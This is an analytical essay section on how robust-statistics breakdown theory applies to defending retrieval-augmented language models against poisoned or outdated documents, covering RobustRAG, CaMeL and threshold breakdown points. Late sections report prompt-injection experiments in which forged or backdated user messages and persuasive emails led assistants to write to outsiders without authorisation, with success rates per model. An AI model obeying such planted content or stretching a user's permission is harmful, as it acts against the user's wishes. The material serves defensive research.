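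## Where does the analogy with robust estimation fail?

The analogy fails most seriously because one passage can change how a language model reads all the others, and because the correct answer may appear in only a minority of honest documents. Several other assumptions of robust statistics also fail for text, though most of them have a partial substitute. The failure of one assumption, that inputs are anonymous, helps the defender.

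### Answers cannot go to infinity

An estimator breaks down when bad data can push it arbitrarily far, but an answer such as "yes" or "Mount Everest" can't be moved arbitrarily far. The 50% limit on breakdown points may not carry over either. *Breakdown and Groups*, by Laurie Davies and Ursula Gather, explains that the limit depends on something more specific than the apparent impossibility of telling good data from bad once the bad are in the majority.

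The proof requires an equivariant estimator, meaning that shifting every reading by some amount shifts the estimate by the same amount. Oja (2005) gives a short version. For ten weighings and any number $c$, adding $c$ to the first five gives one contaminated sample, and subtracting $c$ from the last five gives another. The first sample is the second shifted by $c$, so their estimates differ by exactly $c$, and at least one of them must lie $c/2$ or more from the original estimate. Since $c$ can be as large as we like, five altered readings out of ten can break any equivariant estimator.

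Without this symmetry the limit disappears. Davies and Gather take the least squares estimate of a slope and cut it off at $-n$ and $n$, where $n$ is the number of readings. This estimator can never break down, because it can't leave that range. It also converges to the right slope on clean data, because the range widens as the sample grows. They knew of no proof of a limit below 100% for reasonable estimators that didn't use equivariance.

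The journal printed six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*. Rousseeuw (2005) agreed that the limits come from equivariance. Tyler (2005) accepted that the informal argument about good and bad data makes sense only with a symmetry of this kind. Hampel (2005), who had invented the breakdown point, pointed out that equivariance was never part of the definition. Xuming He (2005) objected that truncating any estimator makes it unbreakable under the definition but defeats the definition's purpose. He suggested that, for a classifier, breakdown could mean doing no better than a random guess.

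Genton and Lucas (2005) proposed that an estimator breaks down when its value no longer carries information about the clean data. They were thinking of cases such as a time series in which one huge outlier drives the estimated link between successive values to zero, the middle of its range. In *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* (2005), Davies and Gather answered with an estimator of male life expectancy that always returns 75, which carries no information about the data but which an insurance company could tolerate. An estimator that always returned 65 would ruin the company, so a definition of breakdown has to take the size of the error into account.

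A yes-or-no vote has a small symmetry: if every document reverses its answer, an even-handed vote must reverse too. Davies and Gather studied this kind of symmetry in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* (2006), using directions that can turn by 180 degrees, and their argument also works for votes. Reversing every document in a five-to-five split leaves the split unchanged, so an even-handed vote can't return either answer, and the limit is again one half. A language model isn't even-handed, however, because what it learned in training may bias it towards one answer before it reads the documents.

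The two-point argument does not assume symmetry, so it still shows that no method can guarantee a correct answer when the documents split five to five and either group could be the honest one.

### A breakdown point for yes-or-no answers

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, supply a definition that does fit text. They ask how many observations somebody must alter to move an estimate by a stated amount $\eta$:

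$$BP_\eta = \frac{1}{n}\min\{m : |T(y) - T(x)| \ge \eta \text{ for some } y \text{ that differs from } x \text{ in at most } m \text{ places}\}.$$

Letting $\eta$ grow without limit gives the ordinary breakdown point. Shifting the median of the ten laboratory weighings by 0.1 grams requires altering two readings, shifting it by 0.2 grams requires altering four, and shifting it without limit requires altering five.

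For a statistical test, which either rejects a hypothesis or doesn't, Ke and Avella Medina define the breakdown point as the smallest share of altered data that reverses the decision. The same definition works for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a system reads ten documents and answers "yes" if at least six say yes. If seven say yes, changing the answer to "no" requires altering two of them, so the threshold breakdown point is 2/10. If all ten say yes, it is 5/10.

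The figure therefore depends on the data as well as on the rule. Ke and Avella Medina found the same in simulated tests, where rejections were harder to reverse when the true effect was larger.

A developer can also require more than a bare majority before the system outputs "yes", which makes sense if a "yes" leads an assistant to pay an invoice.

| "Yes" votes required | Alterations that turn ten "yes" documents into a "no" | Alterations that turn ten "no" documents into a "yes" |
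|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

If a "yes" requires eight of ten votes, an attacker must control 80% of the documents to get a false "yes", well above one half. But an attacker who controls only three documents can block a true "yes".

The two numbers in each row add up to 11, and no rule can beat that total if it answers "yes" when all the documents do and "no" when all the documents do. A small version of the two-point argument shows why. Suppose that turning ten "no" documents into a "yes" takes $b$ alterations. A sample with only $b - 1$ "yes" documents must then produce a "no", and altering $11 - b$ of ten "yes" documents creates such a sample. A cleverer rule can therefore move protection from one answer to the other but can't raise the total.

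An average over many questions will not show these thresholds. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced retrieved chunks of text at random. Raising the share of replaced chunks from 10% to 30% lowered the average F1 score, a measure of answer quality, from 0.548 to 0.442, and the decline looked gradual. The average would probably fall smoothly even if every answer flipped abruptly, because different questions flip at different points. A more informative measure would be the share of questions whose answers stay the same after one document is altered, after two are altered, and so on.

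### Nobody knows the best possible system

Statisticians can identify the best estimator because they assume a model of the data, as Roy and colleagues do when they look for the lowest variance. But even in statistics, a tiny change in the distribution can change which estimator is best, as two bad readings in a thousand did in Tukey's example. Davies and Gather therefore call efficiency "pathologically discontinuous" in their rejoinder.

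Most text tasks have no such model, so the measured loss depends on which undefended system developers choose for comparison. A defended system that answers 72% of questions correctly is two points better than an undefended system that scores 70%, but eight points worse than one that scores 80%. Statisticians can also express a loss of efficiency as the amount of extra data needed to offset it, but a loss of accuracy doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra documents. RobustRAG hardly improved when it retrieved more than ten passages, so a lost percentage point can't be recovered by adding a known number of passages.

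Relative measures can also mislead, because a model that ignores its documents appears robust. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark built on 700 exam questions, reports how far corrupted documents degrade a model's answers, with a value near zero if the model is unaffected. Two models might both answer 60% of questions correctly without documents. One reads its documents and scores 75% with good ones and 60% with corrupted ones. The other ignores its documents and always scores 60%. The second has zero degradation, yet it never does better than the first. Like the fixed life expectancy estimate of 75, it is stable because it learns nothing from its input.

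The practical fix is to compare defences with the best undefended system of the same date, and to also report accuracy without documents. The analogy partly holds for pooled judge scores, because they are numbers and there is a best way to combine them under stated assumptions about the judges' errors.

### One input can change how the model reads the others

An M-estimator applies the same function $\psi$ to every reading. A bad reading can affect the weights of the other nine only through the shared estimate and the measured spread, as happens in masking, and it can't contain an instruction to ignore the other readings.

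A document can change how a model interprets the other documents it reads alongside it. Suppose nine documents say that Everest is the highest mountain, and a tenth says that the other nine are known forgeries and the answer is Mount Fuji. If the model accepts the tenth document's claim, that one document is enough to change the answer, however many correct ones there are.

Xiang and colleagues repair this by changing what the model sees. Let $q$ be the question with its instructions and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the passages. An ordinary system computes the first of these expressions and an isolating one computes the second:

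$$\text{LLM}(q, p_1, \dots, p_k) \qquad\qquad A\big(\text{LLM}(q, p_1), \dots, \text{LLM}(q, p_k)\big).$$

In the second, the forged passage appears in only one term, so it is outvoted nine to one. The rule $A$ that combines the answers must also be safe. If $A$ passes all the answers to another language model, a malicious answer can carry its instruction into that model. RobustRAG avoids this by counting keywords or adding probabilities before it writes the final answer. CaMeL instead restores a fixed procedure by writing its program before it reads any outside text.

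Isolation doesn't help when an authorised and an unauthorised request arrive in the same message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios, none involving an attacker, in which a colleague's email makes two requests of an assistant. The user has authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, which is to write to somebody outside the organisation. The models sometimes extended this permission to the second request. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%.

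When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An explicit rule prevents much of this failure, at least when there is no attacker. But users seldom state such rules, and a rule that is too broad will also block messages the user wanted.

### A single sentence can decide the answer

When one reading is added to a sample of 100 normally distributed readings, Huber's estimator with the usual setting moves by at most about 0.016 standard deviations, so a small share of the data has only a small effect. There is no such limit on the effect of a small part of a text, and a good reader shouldn't want one.

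Suppose a lease has 100 sentences, and one of them says that the tenant may keep a dog. Changing "may" to "may not" reverses the correct answer to a question about dogs. A system that reads both versions correctly must give different answers, so its threshold breakdown point on this question is 1/100. A system that refused to let one sentence decide would have a higher breakdown point and would get one of the leases wrong. (Synonym attacks leave this problem out by design, since their small changes are meant to preserve the correct answer.)

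The closest statistical parallel to a single decisive sentence is the regression in which one reading at $x = 100$ held 99.8% of the information about the slope. Statisticians can sometimes collect more readings at distant values of $x$, and the equivalent for text is repetition. If the lease, a summary and the letting agent's email all mention the dog, an attacker who alters one of them creates a contradiction that a checker can notice. If the decisive sentence appears only once, downweighting it is no defence, and the system has to find out whether the sentence is authentic.

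### The attacker chooses the contamination fraction

Robust statistics usually takes the contamination fraction as given. Hampel's figure of 5 to 10% came from ordinary errors in laboratories and factories, and a statistician who draws readings at random can expect about the same share in the sample. Retrieval instead selects the texts that look most relevant to the question, so an attacker's texts can make up a larger share of the retrieved texts than of the whole collection if they are written to look relevant.

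In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the database for Natural Questions holds about 2.7 million texts, and the model gets eight of them for each question. In their standard setting, one of the eight is poisoned, which is 0.00004% of the database but 12.5% of the texts the model gets. If the system drew eight texts at random, it would pick the poisoned one about once in 335,000 questions. If an attacker got five poisoned texts retrieved for the same question, they would form a majority of the eight, though the database would still be more than 99.999% clean.

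The malicious fraction of the database is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of risk, and the number of malicious passages among those retrieved works better. Xiang and colleagues state their guarantees for a fixed number of such passages, at any rank. They argue that this number will be small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all of the top-ranked sites. This is a judgement about search engines rather than a theorem, and whether it holds depends on the question. Few people write pages about an obscure product, so an attacker could probably fill several of the top places in a search for it.

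The defender can make each place harder to get, for example by accepting only one passage from each publisher. This helps only if becoming a publisher takes money or effort. The operator chooses the members of a panel of judges, but because the judges make some of the same errors, the fraction of bad scores can still jump from one answer to the next.

Corruption can also change the size of the sample, because altered documents can be harder to find. *RAGStress* therefore tracks how often the search returns no documents. An estimator of a weight, by contrast, always has its ten readings, even if some are bad.

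### The majority may be out of date

Suppose somebody asks who runs a museum. Nine of the ten retrieved pages are a year old and name the former director, while the tenth appeared this week and names the new one. All ten were accurate when written.

If a question asks who the director is, and nine of the ten retrieved pages are old and name the former director, a robust method will get the answer wrong. RobustRAG's keyword count is nine to one for the former director. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of consistent documents, which is the nine old ones. A filter that removes outliers would probably remove the only correct page. An undefended model that reads all ten together may use the dates to answer correctly, so the defence may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Retrieving more pages makes the problem worse if most of them are old.

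The statistical model assumes that all the good readings measure the same quantity. Here nine pages give last year's answer and one gives today's. Xiang and colleagues divide passages into useful, irrelevant and malicious ones, but the old pages fit none of these groups, because they were written honestly and support the wrong answer. In the vote, the contamination fraction is 90%, even though there is no attacker.

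Weighting pages by age would help the new page, but it would also help new false pages. If a page loses half its weight every $h$ months, the nine pages from a year ago have a combined weight of $9 \times 2^{-12/h}$, and the new page outweighs them if $h$ is below 3.8 months. With the same weighting, a single false page from this week would outweigh nine true ones from last year. Xiang and colleagues decline to rely on timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. Even reliable dates wouldn't solve the problem, since a newly written false page would have an accurate recent date.

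The same disagreement about majorities exists in statistics. Tyler gives an example in which 80% of the data follow a standard normal distribution and the other 20% form a tight cluster around 5. An M-estimator that gives distant readings no weight will settle on the small cluster if its cutoff is narrow and on the large group if it is wider. Tyler doubts that the first result is simply an error. In computer vision, a tight cluster may be the object somebody is looking for, and the scattered majority may be noise. We can't tell which group matters from the numbers alone or from a count of documents.

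### Documents often have a source that somebody can check

Most of the estimators described so far use only the values of the readings, not who took them. Documents have publishers, authors and delivery records. A defence that uses this information can exceed the one-half limit, for a reason Davies and Gather give in their rejoinder.

Breakdown points above one half are possible whenever the contamination can't reproduce the signal. The proof of the one-half limit works by copying part of the data. Take three readings of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and add an exact copy of all three, shifted upwards by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, every equivariant estimator breaks down on these six numbers. But if one of the copied numbers is off by 0.01, an estimator that searches for the exact pattern of the first three can still find the original. Davies and Gather also show a cat's smile, drawn in dots, gradually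 disappearing into random noise. A program can find the smile even when most of the dots are noise, because the noise doesn't reproduce it.

A digital signature is a pattern designed to be impossible to imitate. Suppose the new museum page carries the museum's signature and the system follows any page signed by the museum. An attacker who rewrites all nine other pages then can't change the answer. The rule that the two breakdown counts add up to at most 11 no longer applies, because it assumes that the attacker can alter any document. The signed page also solves the problem of the outdated majority, if the signature covers the date.

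The signature is now the weak point. If an attacker steals the museum's key, one document in ten is enough to corrupt the answer. A signature also shows only who published a page, and an honest museum can still make a mistake. With several independent trusted sources, the system could take a vote among them, and the one-half limit would then apply to those sources rather than to all the documents.

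Evidence of a text's source must come from outside the text. A sentence that names its own source is only more text, and models accept such sentences too readily. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker wrote forged user messages to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6, and dated one of them later than the user's real restriction. The attacker's best emails, unchanged, also fooled GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89% and Gemini 3 Pro in 93%.

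Checking provenance doesn't help when a genuine sender makes a false claim. If a real colleague writes that an important client has been waiting since Monday, confirming the colleague's identity won't establish whether the claim is true. In another experiment, the attacker was told not to invent quotations or earlier agreements and to rely on persuasion, for example by warning that a delay would harm the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-5.2. The 79% figure is probably too high for persuasion alone, because the attacker sometimes broke its instructions and claimed that the user had agreed.
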